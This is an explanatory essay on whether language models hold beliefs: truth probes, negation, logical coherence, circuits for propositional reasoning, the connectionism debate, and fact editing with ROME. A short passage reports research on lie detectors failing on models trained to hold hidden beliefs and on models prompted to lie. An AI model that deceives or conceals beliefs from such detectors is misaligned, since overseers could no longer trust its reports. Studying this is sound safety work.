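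Tang and colleagues found a clear case of decodable information that a model doesn't use. After "Remove the jar from Box 2", a probe could detect that the jar was no longer in Box 2 from the vector at "jar" or, even more accurately, from the vector at "2". Erasing the component that the probe read at "jar", in the earlier layers, made the model list the jar among the box's contents again, but erasing it at "2" had no such effect. Strengthening the opposite signal at "2" did not bring the jar back either, which suggests that a second copy of the information elsewhere doesn't explain why the erasure had no effect.

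The model therefore seems to record that the jar is gone, but not which box it came from. In the original test passages, this made no difference because each object was in only one box. Tang and colleagues predicted that the model would fail when the box mattered and wrote new passages to check. The table shows how often each model left out an object it should have listed.

| Passage | Question | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
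|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. "Remove the hat from Box 0." | Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3. "Remove the pill from Box 0." | Box 3 | 56% | 27% |
| "Remove the peach in Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0." | Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

The first passage is a doubtful test because the instruction makes no sense as written, and a person might also assume that the writer meant Box 3. The second passage is a fairer test because it changes only the truth of "There is a pill in Box 0", which is logically independent of "There is a pill in Box 3". Both models often treated the statement about Box 3 as false too.

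Erasing the removal signal at the object's token restored the missing object in 59 to 74 per cent of the failures with the hat and the pill. It helped less with the peach (24 per cent for the smaller model), where the model also has to track which instruction came last.

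## Do truth values inside a model combine as logic requires?

If a network encodes "Greg is a nurse" as true, it should encode "Greg is not a nurse" as false. It should encode "Greg is a nurse and Greg is male" as true if it encodes both parts as true, and as false otherwise. Only the truth values of the parts should matter, so two statements about the moon should combine in the same way as two statements about Greg.

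### Limits on probabilities

Many probes output a probability instead of a plain "true" or "false", and so do language models when they answer questions. Logic restricts these numbers too. The probabilities of P and not P must add up to 1. If P has probability a and Q has probability b, their conjunction must satisfy

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ Pr(P and Q) ≤ min(a, b)

Suppose a probe gives P a probability of 0.7 and Q a probability of 0.6. The probability of their conjunction must then be between 0.3 and 0.6. The table shows the resulting probability of each row of the truth table if the probe gives the conjunction 0.42, 0.2 or 0.65.

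| P | Q | Conjunction at 0.42 | Conjunction at 0.2 | Conjunction at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.42 | 0.2 | 0.65 |
| true | false | 0.28 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| false | true | 0.18 | 0.4 | −0.05 |
| false | false | 0.12 | −0.1 | 0.35 |

The last two columns each contain a negative probability, which is impossible.

Any probability from 0.3 to 0.6 is coherent for the conjunction. The product of the two probabilities, 0.42, is correct only if P and Q are statistically independent, and a model that has learnt that male nurses are rare should give a lower value. So the probabilities of two propositions, unlike their truth values, only limit the value of their conjunction to a range.

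### Truth directions

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. They used simple statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, which the models were very likely to judge correctly.

Marks and Tegmark looked for where a model records the truth of a statement. They asked it to label "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as true or false, and replaced some of its activation vectors with those from a run with "Toronto" instead of "Chicago". This affected the answer at three places: the city's name, the end of the statement, and the point where the model was about to answer. Marks and Tegmark studied the vectors at the end of the statement, where the model has processed all of it but does not yet have to give a label.

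Their simplest probe uses the difference between the average vector of the true statements, μ⁺, and that of the false ones, μ⁻:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The invented encoding of "nurse" as (1, 0) and "male" as (−0.6, 0.8) shows why this is useful. If all four cases are equally common, the average vector is (0.7, 0.4) for nurses and (−0.3, 0.4) for everyone else. The difference is (1, 0), the vector that being a nurse adds. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, tends towards weights proportional to (1, 0.75). Those weights are better for reading the value, but they are the wrong vector to add to change it.

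In the two larger models, probes trained on statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and their counterparts with "smaller" were more than 95 per cent accurate on statements about Spanish words. The two sets of statements have little in common except that each statement is true or false.

A probe could also be detecting how probable the text is. To check, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on non-factual text that ended with a likely or unlikely token. These probes did worse than chance on some statements with "not", where true text is often improbable. For example, the 70-billion-weight model assigns "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in".

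They then added θ to the vectors of false statements about Spanish words, or subtracted it from the vectors of true ones, and measured how the model's labels changed. In the table, 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model labelled the altered statements as confidently as unaltered statements with the opposite truth value.

| Training data | Type of probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
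|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, with and without "not" | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Numbers, "larger" and "smaller" | Difference in means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The model therefore uses something along these directions when it labels a statement. That something may not be truth alone, since a direction for probable text also had a large effect (last row). This may be partly because truth and probability are closely correlated for the Spanish statements (r = 0.95).

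The interventions also tested only how the model labeled the altered statement. A test of whether truth values combine correctly would check related statements too. If an intervention makes the model treat "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'" as false, the model should treat its negation as true and a conjunction that contains it as false.

### The trouble with "not"

Early truth probes failed on negation. Azaria and Mitchell trained a small network to classify statements as true or false from a language model's activation vectors, using only statements without "not". *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) found that neither this method nor a second one generalised to negated statements. In one test on common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations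 in LLMs*). Training the probes on some other negated sentences did not solve the problem.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with two directions instead of one. They approximated the vector for a statement as

a ≈ μ + τt_G + τp·t_P

Here μ is the average vector for statements of the same topic and form, τ is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and p is 1 if the statement is affirmative and −1 if it contains "not". The vector t_G is the general truth direction, and t_P is the polarity-sensitive one. The table shows the amount of each direction in four statements. The last column adds the two amounts, which is roughly what a probe would measure if it were trained only on affirmative statements and both directions were equally strong.

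| Statement | Truth value | Amount of t_G | Amount of t_P | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhopal is in India | true | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Bhopal is in Canada | false | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Bhopal is not in India | false | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bhopal is not in Canada | true | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The sum separates the affirmative statements perfectly but gives both negated statements the same score. A probe needs examples with "not" to learn to use t_G alone.

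The t_P column gives the truth value of the statement without its "not", so it is 1 whenever the statement names the country Bhopal is really in, whether it says Bhopal is or is not there. t_G gives the truth value of the whole statement. If the formula is right, the vector contains the truth values of both P and not P, and the two are related as logic requires.

Bürger and colleagues' formula also makes sense of an odd result from Marks and Tegmark. In the early layers of the 13-billion-weight model, the direction from false to true for negated statements about cities was opposite to the one for affirmative statements. In later layers the two directions became perpendicular, and later still they lined up. The formula gives the direction as t_G + t_P for affirmative statements and t_G − t_P for negated ones. These are opposite if t_G is absent, perpendicular if t_G and t_P have the same length,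 and identical if t_P is absent. The model may therefore first work out whether Bhopal is in India and then apply the "not". Nobody has shown this directly, and the two studies used different models.

Bürger and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama 3 8B, and found similar pairs of directions in Gemma, Mistral and Llama 2 models. When they ranked statements along t_G, a true statement scored higher than a false one 98 per cent of the time (an AUROC of 0.98, where chance is 0.5), whether or not the statements contained "not". A classifier based on t_G was 94 per cent accurate on topics it had not been trained on. It used a second direction to adjust its cut-off, because affirmative and negated statements needed slightly different cut-offs.

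### "And" and "or"

Bürger and colleagues also built compound statements with templates such as "It is the case both that … and that …". They had learnt t_G from simple statements and their negations, but it also separated true compounds from false ones. Adding compounds to the training data improved the separation only slightly.

Two directions don't fully capture the structure, however. After the researchers removed t_G and t_P from the vectors, a new direction trained on statements about cities still worked for compounds about other topics, provided the training data included conjunctions. They claim only that truth takes up at least two dimensions.

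A probe can be accurate on compound statements and still give inconsistent readings. Suppose it classifies 94 per cent of simple statements and 94 per cent of conjunctions correctly, with independent errors. For two true statements and their conjunction, all three readings would be right 83 per cent of the time (0.94³). In nearly all the other cases, the readings would contradict one another, for example by counting both parts as true and the conjunction as false. To measure consistency, researchers need to compare the readings within each matched set of P, Q and "P and Q", not just average the accuracy for each type of statement.

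A similar problem affects tests of negation. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trains probes on affirmative statements and tests them on negated ones, in Llama models with 7 to 70 billion weights. It hypothesizes that success depends more on the language model than on the type of probe, which would fit the finding that truth directions line up better in larger models. But it counts any probe with an AUROC above 0.5 as successful, and such a probe could still assign P and not-P probabilities that add up to 1.4 instead of 1.

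Probes that sort every statement into true or false also have no category for statements that a model may have no information about, such as "The number of stars in the Milky Way is even." The model can still be coherent if it gives this statement and its negation probability 0.5 each, and their disjunction probability 1. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) argue in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* that existing methods rest on three flawed assumptions, and propose a probe with more than two classes.

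### One mark for every true statement

A truth direction does not identify which statement is true. In Bürger and colleagues' formula, μ is the same for all affirmative statements about cities, so "Bhopal is in India" and "Paris is in France" get the same vector. The real vectors also contain information about the particular cities, but the formula leaves it out because it is unrelated to truth. A high reading along t_G means "true", but the researcher knows which statement it applies to only because they know which sentence the model has just processed.

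The model can reuse a shared truth direction for each new statement, so the number of dimensions doesn't limit how many propositions can vary freely, as it would if each proposition needed its own direction. But the model then has to keep each truth value attached to its statement, just as it has to keep Greg's job separate from Laura's. If a passage contained one true and one false statement, and the model added their vectors, the two truth values would cancel and nobody could tell from t_G which statement was true. Separate vectors at the ends of the two sentences avoid this.

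Unlike one of Carnap's state descriptions, a truth direction gives a value to a sentence only when the model processes that sentence, so finding one does not produce a list of the model's beliefs.

A shared direction may be useful because logically independent propositions can be statistically dependent. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a single-layer transformer on artificial text in which true statements tended to occur with other true statements, and false with false. The model first memorised individual facts and then, over a longer period, learnt to separate true from false along a line, which helped it predict later tokens.

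Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all texts are careful, with 95 per cent of their statements true, and half are careless, with 50 per cent true. Before reading anything, a model should assign a probability of 0.73 to a statement being true. After one true statement, this rises to 0.79, and after one false statement it falls to 0.54. The statements may be about different subjects, so it is useful for the model to record truth in a form that does not depend on the subject.

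The same training could make a model's truth readings less independent. If a passage contains several false statements, the next statement may get a lower reading even when the model has good evidence that it is true. Ravfogel and colleagues also found support for their account in pretrained language models, but truth directions may also arise in other ways.

### When a reading counts as a belief

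Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards, each a matter of degree, for treating an internal representation as a belief. Accuracy requires that the representation is mostly right about things the model should know. Coherence requires that it follows logic or the rules of probability, and covers compound sentences as well as simple ones. Uniformity requires that the same method can be used to read it across subjects. Use requires that it influences what the model does, as a belief should.

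Each standard is too weak on its own. For example, a probe can be coherent without tracking truth. It would handle "not", "and" and "or" perfectly if it followed any one row of a truth table, but only one row is correct. Herrmann and Levinstein raise this objection to Burns and colleagues' method, which searches for a direction along which statements and their negations get opposite values. That direction could instead track what is true in a story, or what most Westerners believe.

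Coherence also requires that different wordings of the same proposition, such as "Seventy is larger than fifty" and "Fifty is smaller than seventy", get the same truth value. In Marks and Tegmark's plots of the 13-billion-weight model, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger" and "smaller", so reading both kinds of statement along the same direction would make one of these sentences appear true and the other false. The 70-billion-weight model had a common direction for both, so it was more coherent in this respect.

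Herrmann and Levinstein saw "some weak evidence against uniformity" in the different directions for affirmative and negated statements. They would count it as two ways of storing truth if a model used the same line for two subjects but reversed it for one. Shortly afterwards, Bürger and colleagues found a general direction that works for both affirmative and negated statements and for six topics, which largely answers this concern. It does not establish uniformity for disputed questions, where nobody can check whether the readings match what the model believes.

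It is harder to test whether a model uses its representation of truth as a belief. A belief should affect much more than the label the model gives to a statement. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, a person about to go out in the rain can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If an experimenter alters the model's internal state so that it represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, the model should stop recommending the umbrella.

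Recent results on lying suggest that uniformity is still a problem. A detector trained on simple statements should also work when a model has a reason to deceive. Bürger and colleagues' classifier passed a test of this, correctly sorting 94 per cent of 104 clear lies and honest replies from role-playing scenarios. But Cooney (2026) evaluated four detectors on harder cases in *Did you lie?* and concluded that current methods cannot support confident claims about what models believe.

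Cooney tested four detectors in two ways. The first test used prompts that gave 31 models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion weights, various reasons to lie. All four detectors worked better on more capable models. The second test used 13 models trained to have hidden beliefs, which Cooney verified in the reasoning the models wrote before answering. The three detectors that relied on activation vectors or output probabilities did much worse on these models. The fourth, which used the written reasoning, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but Cooney notes that this is partly because the beliefs had been selected for being visible in that reasoning.

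### Finding an assignment that makes a formula true

Studies of truth directions use models trained on text with many sentences containing "not", "and" and "or". To find out whether a network learns a connective as a general operation, researchers have to control which combinations it sees in training. *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks* (Langedijk, Jumelet and Zuidema, 2025) does this with small networks trained only on logical formulas.

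The networks had to produce truth values that make a formula true. For "not a, and either b or c", one correct answer is that a is false and b is true, which leaves out c because its value then makes no difference. The formulas had up to five variables and 35 symbols. They also used "if and only if" and "xor", which is true when exactly one of its two parts is true. Each network trained on 800,000 examples.

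Langedijk and colleagues compared a standard transformer, a transformer that also received each symbol's place in the formula's structure, a graph network whose connections follow that structure, and an LSTM, which reads the symbols in order. All four got between 87 and 94 per cent of new formulas right. The task was fairly easy, since on average half of the complete assignments made a formula true.

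They then trained new networks on data that left out one combination of connectives. To remove "not (a or b)", for example, they replaced it with "not a and not b", which is true in the same cases. The training data still expressed the missing formula's meaning and contained "not" and "or" separately. The table shows the networks' accuracy on short formulas with the missing combination. Random guessing would be right about 26 per cent of the time over the whole test set.

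| Combination missing from training | Transformer | Transformer with structure | LSTM | Graph network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not (A or B) | 18% | 15% | 25% | 22% |
| not (A and B) | 35% | 69% | 70% | 84% |
| not (A xor B) | 25% | 59% | 71% | 61% |
| "not" before the variable b | 98% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| "and" with an "xor" as one part | 97% | 89% | 92% | 76% |
| "if and only if" with a negated part | 98% | 85% | 96% | 89% |

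The networks handled most combinations well. A network that had seen "not" with four variables could apply it to a fifth, which suggests that it treated variables as interchangeable. But the standard transformer could not apply "not" to a connective unless it had seen the two together in training. It seems to have learnt a separate operation for each kind of negated formula, so a network that can negate "A and B" may be unable to negate "A or B".

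The most common mistake was to ignore the "not". In 49 to 64 per cent of tests with the three negated connectives, the standard transformer wrongly gave the same answer as when Langedijk and colleagues deleted the "not", which made that answer correct. Building the structure of the formula into the network helped with "and" and "xor" but not with "or", and none of the networks could solve even "not (a or b)". Part of the difference may be due to chance, because "not (A and B)" is true in three of the four rows of the truth table, while "not (A or B)" is true in only one.

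The experiment shows that a network can perform almost perfectly on a wide range of formulas without having a general "not", so good results on familiar sentences are weak evidence that truth values combine by a general rule. It does not establish that a large language model lacks a general "not", because these networks had fewer than 2 million weights and the experiment measured their answers rather than their activation vectors.

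### A circuit for choosing the relevant fact

*A Implies B* (2024) examines how language models solve short problems in propositional logic. A typical problem has two rules, "P or Q implies R" and "S implies T". It also states that P is true, Q is false and S is true, and asks for the value of R. The prompt includes four or six solved examples, which lead the model to give the relevant fact first, then the rule, then the answer. Here it should begin with P, because P makes "P or Q" true.

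The paper studies Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B. The two smaller models solved about 70 and 83 per cent of the problems with "or", and did less well on those with "and". The largest solved 86 per cent of both kinds.

The researchers looked for the attention heads responsible, which are parts of a transformer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. They changed the question from R to T, which makes S the relevant fact, and copied the output of one head at a time from the altered run into the original. If this pushed the model from P towards S, they counted the head as part of the circuit. They also replaced everything outside the circuit with values from the altered run, to check that the circuit was enough to produce the original answer.

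All three models had four groups of heads, which do the following in order:

1. Find the rule that the question is about. In one such head of Gemma-2-9B, more than 85 per cent of the attention went to the variable at the end of the right rule.
2. Move information about that rule to the place where the answer begins.
3. Look up the facts. About 60 per cent of one head's attention went to the sentence with the right fact.
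4. Select the variable to write first.

The model starts most of this work only after it reaches the question, even though it could have combined the rules and facts earlier. It derives the value it needs rather than keeping a completed truth table of the five variables. CodeLlama similarly worked out the contents of only the box it had to describe.

*A Implies B* provides good evidence that the models handle rules and facts in separate steps. Its evidence about the connective itself is weaker, because the analysis stops at the model's first word, before the model writes the value of R. The choice between P and Q depends on what "or" means, and Gemma-2-27B also has attention heads that respond to the logical operator. These heads seem to be absent or unimportant in the 9-billion-weight model. But the prompt states the facts using the words "true" and "false", so the circuit need not involve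 the truth directions that probes find for statements about cities.

A model can reason accurately without such a tidy circuit. The researchers trained small three-layer transformers on the same problems, and these models were almost always right even though they mixed the steps together, for example by using the same components to process facts and write the proof.

### Consistency in answers

A model's answers can be inconsistent even if its internal truth values are not. Suppose a model encodes everything correctly but is instructed to give the opposite of every correct answer. If P is true and Q is false, it will answer that P is false, Q is true and "P and Q" is true. These answers are inconsistent because "P and Q" can't be true if P is false. But its answers about P and "not P" will still be opposite, so a test that used only negation would miss the inconsistency.

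Negation has been a common test of models' answers. In 2023, Truong, Baldwin and colleagues evaluated GPT-Neo, GPT-3 and InstructGPT on a range of negation benchmarks in *Language models are not naysayers*, which Langedijk and colleagues cite as evidence that language models have trouble with "not". Those models are much weaker than the ones in use in 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to how consistently current models answer.

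Consistency can also mean that a model follows the rule it claims to follow. In an experiment from *Compositional Representations of Logic in Large Language Models*, a 2025 student paper, models saw labelled examples of a made-up category, such as things that are green or yellow. They had to state the rule and then label new objects. Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 3.3 70B did better than GPT-4, though the scores are not strictly comparable because the GPT-4 results came from an earlier study with a slightly different measure. Smaller models often did poorly at this combined task, although they could label objects well when they did not have to state a rule.

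A model that states the rule "green or yellow" and labels objects accordingly may have used one internal representation of the rule to do both. It could also have labelled the objects by their similarity to the examples and then produced a rule that fitted its labels. Its answers would be equally consistent either way. *Compositional Representations of Logic in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes to distinguish these possibilities by intervening on the activation vectors, but describes the results of its search for internal logical operators as pending.

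## Can one stored fact be changed without disturbing the others?

A language model can complete "Paris is the capital of" with "France" without a reference text, so the fact must be stored in its weights. Chalmers relates this to the distinction between dispositional beliefs, which people have even when asleep, and occurrent beliefs, which are active at a particular moment. A network would hold the first kind in its weights and the second in its activations. Because a model's stored facts all share the same weights, they may not be causally independent. Philosophers argued about this for three decades before anyone could test it on a large language model.

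### Beliefs as separate items

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that beliefs do not exist if certain neural networks are the right models of human memory, but they took no position on whether those models are right. (William Ramsey is not the Frank Ramsey who criticised the *Tractatus*.)

On their account, common sense treats beliefs as separate states that have meanings and cause other beliefs and actions. They called this propositional modularity. For example, Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. He couldn't have had that belief without knowing about cars, keys and refrigerators, but once he has that background, he can gain or lose the belief on its own.

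Common sense also assumes that people use some of their beliefs on a given occasion and not others. Inspector Clouseau knows that the butler claims to have stayed at the village hotel and come back on the morning train. He also knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. If he concludes the butler is lying, he may have relied on the fact about the hotel, the one about the train, or both. We assume that one of these possibilities is correct, even if Clouseau can't tell us which.

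In most earlier psychological models of memory, one stored fact could be changed without disturbing the others. In a semantic network, for instance, each proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. Deleting the node removes that proposition and leaves the others unchanged.

### Sixteen propositions in 73 numbers

Ramsey and colleagues built a network, Network A, that stores propositions differently. It has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, with 68 weights and five biases. They trained it to judge the 16 propositions in this table until its output was above 0.9 for every true one and below 0.1 for every false one. A dash marks a combination they left out of the training set.

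| | fur | paws | fleas | legs | scales | fins | gills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have | true | true | true | true | false | false | – |
| Cats have | true | true | true | – | – | false | false |
| Fish have | – | – | false | false | true | true | true |

The network needs its hidden units. Suppose it instead added a score for the animal to a score for the body part and answered "true" if the total was above zero. Dogs would need a higher score than fish because dogs have legs and fish don't, but fish would also need a higher score than dogs because fish have scales and dogs don't.

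Network B learned the same sixteen propositions and a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs". Ramsey and colleagues found that the two networks' weights differed in many places throughout, and they could not identify any of these differences as the new proposition. In both networks, each answer depends on many weights, and each weight affects many answers. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of one proposition played a causal role in a particular answer. If human memory works like this, nothing in it corresponds to Clouseau's belief about the train.

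They also argued from what believers have in common. Psychology treats people who believe that dogs have fur as a group it can generalise about. Networks A and B both store this proposition, as would networks trained on a few more or a few fewer propositions, but described in terms of their weights and units, these networks share nothing that distinguishes them from networks that don't store it.

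One objection was that such networks are poor models of memory, since a person can learn where the keys are by being told once. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many networks trained in the usual way cannot learn from a single exposure like this, and that they are prone to catastrophic interference, in which new learning overwrites old. Ramsey and colleagues could accept this, because they claimed only to show what would follow if the models were right. But they denied that their networks merely memorise. Network A correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", neither of which was in its training set.

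The network could answer a question about cats' legs because cats resemble dogs in the propositions it had learned, and the same weights serve both animals. A network that stored each of the sixteen propositions separately would have no basis for an answer. Sharing weights lets a network generalise, but it also makes it hard to change one proposition alone.

### Whether shared weights rule out separate facts

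Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, found a gap in the argument made by Ramsey and colleagues. They inferred that the representation of one proposition plays no causal role because no separate part of the network represents that proposition. This follows only if a representation has to be a separate part in order to have effects, and they gave no argument for that. Egan compares beliefs with the gene for sickle cell anaemia, which molecular genetics treats as a distinct cause of the disease even though the chemical structure that realises it may not be a significant unit in biochemistry.

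Forster and Saidel replied in 1994 with what they called a clear and concrete counterexample, in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*. Egan describes it as a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* says they hold that sophisticated enough analysis can pick out the causally relevant pieces of stored information. A defender of the 1990 argument can answer that any truly separate part of such a network is no longer truly distributed.

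The codes that Ramsey and colleagues used for their inputs allow a more direct test. Each proposition has eight binary digits for the animal and eight for what it has:

| Dogs | Cats | Fish | scales | fins | gills | legs | fleas | eggs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11000011 | 11001100 | 11110000 | 00110000 | 00001100 | 00000011 | 00111100 | 00111111 | 11001000 |

The first digit of the second half is 0 in all sixteen original propositions and 1 in "eggs". Because that input is 0 for the original propositions, the four weights connecting it to the hidden units have no effect on the sixteen answers. Someone could set those weights so that "eggs" has exactly the same effect on the hidden units as "scales". Network A would then accept "Fish have eggs", because it accepts "Fish have scales", and it would reject "Dogs have eggs". Its outputs for the original propositions would not change,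 so adding the seventeenth proposition does not require widespread changes to the weights. Network B's weights differ from Network A's throughout because training adjusts all the weights together. Two networks trained on the same sixteen propositions from different random starting weights would differ too.

Changing an old proposition is harder. Digit by digit, the code for "Dogs have fleas" equals the code for "Dogs have legs" plus the code for "Cats have fur" (which ends in 00001111) minus the code for "Cats have fins". The hidden units receive weighted sums of these digits, so any change to the first layer that preserves the sums for those three propositions also preserves the sums for "Dogs have fleas". Making the network deny that dogs have fleas therefore requires changing either its internal response to at least one of the other three or the later weights, which all sixteen propositions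 share. Either change would affect other answers, though they might stay on the right side of the cut-off.

In both cases the network stores its propositions in a distributed way. Whether one proposition can be changed without disturbing the others depends on whether its input is linearly independent of theirs. The input for "Fish have eggs" is independent, but the input for "Dogs have fleas" is not, because the sixteen original codes span only six dimensions.

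### Which belief caused the answer

The philosopher Andy Clark agreed that we should be able to say which belief caused an action, but thought this did not require a separate piece of the network for each belief. On his proposal, as Stich explains it in *Do True Believers Exist?*, a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. Suppose someone sees a car crash and calls the emergency services. They wouldn't have called if they hadn't believed there was a crash, but they would have called even if they hadn't believed that cats have fur.

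Stich objected that this test fails when a second belief would have led to the same conclusion. Suppose Clouseau relied on his belief about the train. Without it, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and concluded the same thing. The test would then wrongly count the belief about the train as irrelevant.

With a neural network, an experimenter may be able to avoid this problem by removing the information about the train while holding the parts that would retrieve the information about the hotel in the state they had during the original run. If the conclusion disappears, the network was relying on the information about the train. The test requires the two pieces of information to have separable effects, which Ramsey and colleagues doubted. The circuit experiments in *A Implies B* suggest that facts stated in a prompt do have separable effects, since certain attention heads retrieved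 the one fact that the answer needed.

Clark also answered the claim that networks with the same knowledge have nothing in common. In "Connectionist Minds" (1990), he pointed out that networks can be described at a higher level than single weights, such as by the clusters that their activation vectors form. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Jeffrey Elman's language networks of the same year, where nouns cluster apart from verbs, and "boy" and "cat" lie closer to each other than to "ball". Networks that start from different random weights often end up with similar clusters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites later work by Laakso and Cottrell (2000), who found strongly similar activation patterns in networks that had learned the same task, even when their structures differed.

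Ramsey and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. An activation pattern lasts only while the network processes an input, but a person can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it. One could identify the belief with the network's disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues answered that the dispositions for different propositions depend on the same weights, so it is unclear what it would mean for one disposition to contribute to an answer while another doesn't. The clusters show that different networks can organise concepts in the same way, but they don't separate one stored proposition from another.

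Ramsey and colleagues also conceded that their networks might encode each proposition separately through some hidden system. A word processor scatters the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, yet someone who knows how the storage works can erase that sentence without erasing any others. They wrote that discovering such a system in networks like theirs would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought it was up to their critics to find one.

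### Locating a fact in a language model

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues tried to find and rewrite single facts in GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. Their method for finding a fact, causal tracing, compares three runs on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle".

1. The model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save all its activation vectors.
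2. They add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" at the input, which makes "Seattle" less probable.
3. They repeat the noisy run but restore one activation vector from the first run, and measure how much of the probability returns.

On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector at the last token of the subject, in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and little from attention at that token.

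Meng and colleagues therefore treated a middle feed-forward layer as a memory that stores values under keys. The layer first turns the token's activation vector into a longer vector k, the key, then multiplies k by a matrix W to produce the value v = Wk. On this view, "Space Needle" produces a key, and the corresponding value contains information about the Space Needle, including its location.

To change the location, their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), first finds the subject's key k\* and searches for a value v\* that makes the model give the new answer. It then changes the matrix to

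W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Multiplying W′ by k\* gives exactly v\*. The matrix C summarises the keys from a large sample of Wikipedia text, and C⁻¹ reduces the change along directions that are common among other keys. The added term is a column multiplied by a row, so it is a matrix of rank one.

An example with two people shows why C is needed. Let Greg's key be (1, 0) and Laura's (0.6, 0.8), and let the memory return 1 for a nurse and 0 for anyone else. The weights (1, −0.75) return 1 for Greg and 0 for Laura. We want to change Greg's value to 0.

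| Change to the weights | New weights | Greg | Laura |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1, −0.75) | 1 | 0 |
| along Greg's own key: (−1, 0) | (0, −0.75) | 0 | −0.6 |
| perpendicular to Laura's key: (−1, 0.75) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Both changes correct Greg's value, but only the second leaves Laura's unchanged. If C contains mostly keys like Laura's, ROME's formula gives a change close to the second. If we added a third person to this two-dimensional space, generally no direction would be perpendicular to both Laura's key and the new one, so the formula could only keep the total disturbance small. GPT-2 XL's keys have 6,400 entries, which allows more perpendicular directions, but the model has to store far more than 6,400 facts. "Dogs have fleas" was hard to change for the same reason.

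Meng and colleagues tested the method on thousands of false facts, such as a landmark being in the wrong city. An edit succeeds if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. To test whether the edit disturbed other facts, they checked whether the old answer stayed more probable than the new one for similar subjects.

| GPT-2 XL | Edited fact | Edited fact, reworded | Similar subjects unchanged |
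|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME came close to changing one fact alone, while ordinary fine-tuning spread the new answer to similar subjects. However, the test for similar subjects was mild because its prompts never mentioned the edited subject. *Detecting Edit Failures in Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier et al., 2023) added a mention of the edited fact before each prompt and found much more interference.

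### Editing a fact where it isn't stored

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues, working mainly with GPT-J, found almost no relation between the strength of causal tracing effects in a layer and the success of edits there. If ROME works because it rewrites the place where a fact is stored, edits should work best where those effects are strongest. Success depended heavily on which layer the researchers edited, but once they knew the layer, the tracing result for a fact barely helped them predict how well the edit would work. They could often change a fact in a layer where tracing had found little sign of it.

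The two methods may measure different things. Causal tracing measures which vectors carry enough information to restore an answer. An edit only has to add a signal strong enough to change the answer, and it can do that anywhere between subject and output. In the two-person memory, adding a later unit that turns Greg's 1 into a 0 would give the same output as changing the stored weights, but would leave the original record in place.

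ROME's success is therefore weaker evidence of separate encodings than it first seems. An edit to a language model may only override the stored item, rather than remove it as erasing a sentence in the word processor does. The usual tests are based on the model's answers, so they cannot distinguish overriding from removal.

### Facts that should change too

Egan doubted that people can gain or lose beliefs strictly one at a time. If Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also forgets that he unplugged something, and he no longer knows that nobody can reach him by phone.

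A good edit must leave unrelated facts as they were and change the facts that follow from the edited one. If a model is edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it should still place the Louvre in Paris, but it should now place the Eiffel Tower in Italy. A memory that stored every sentence completely independently would preserve the unrelated facts but would not update the facts that follow from the edit.

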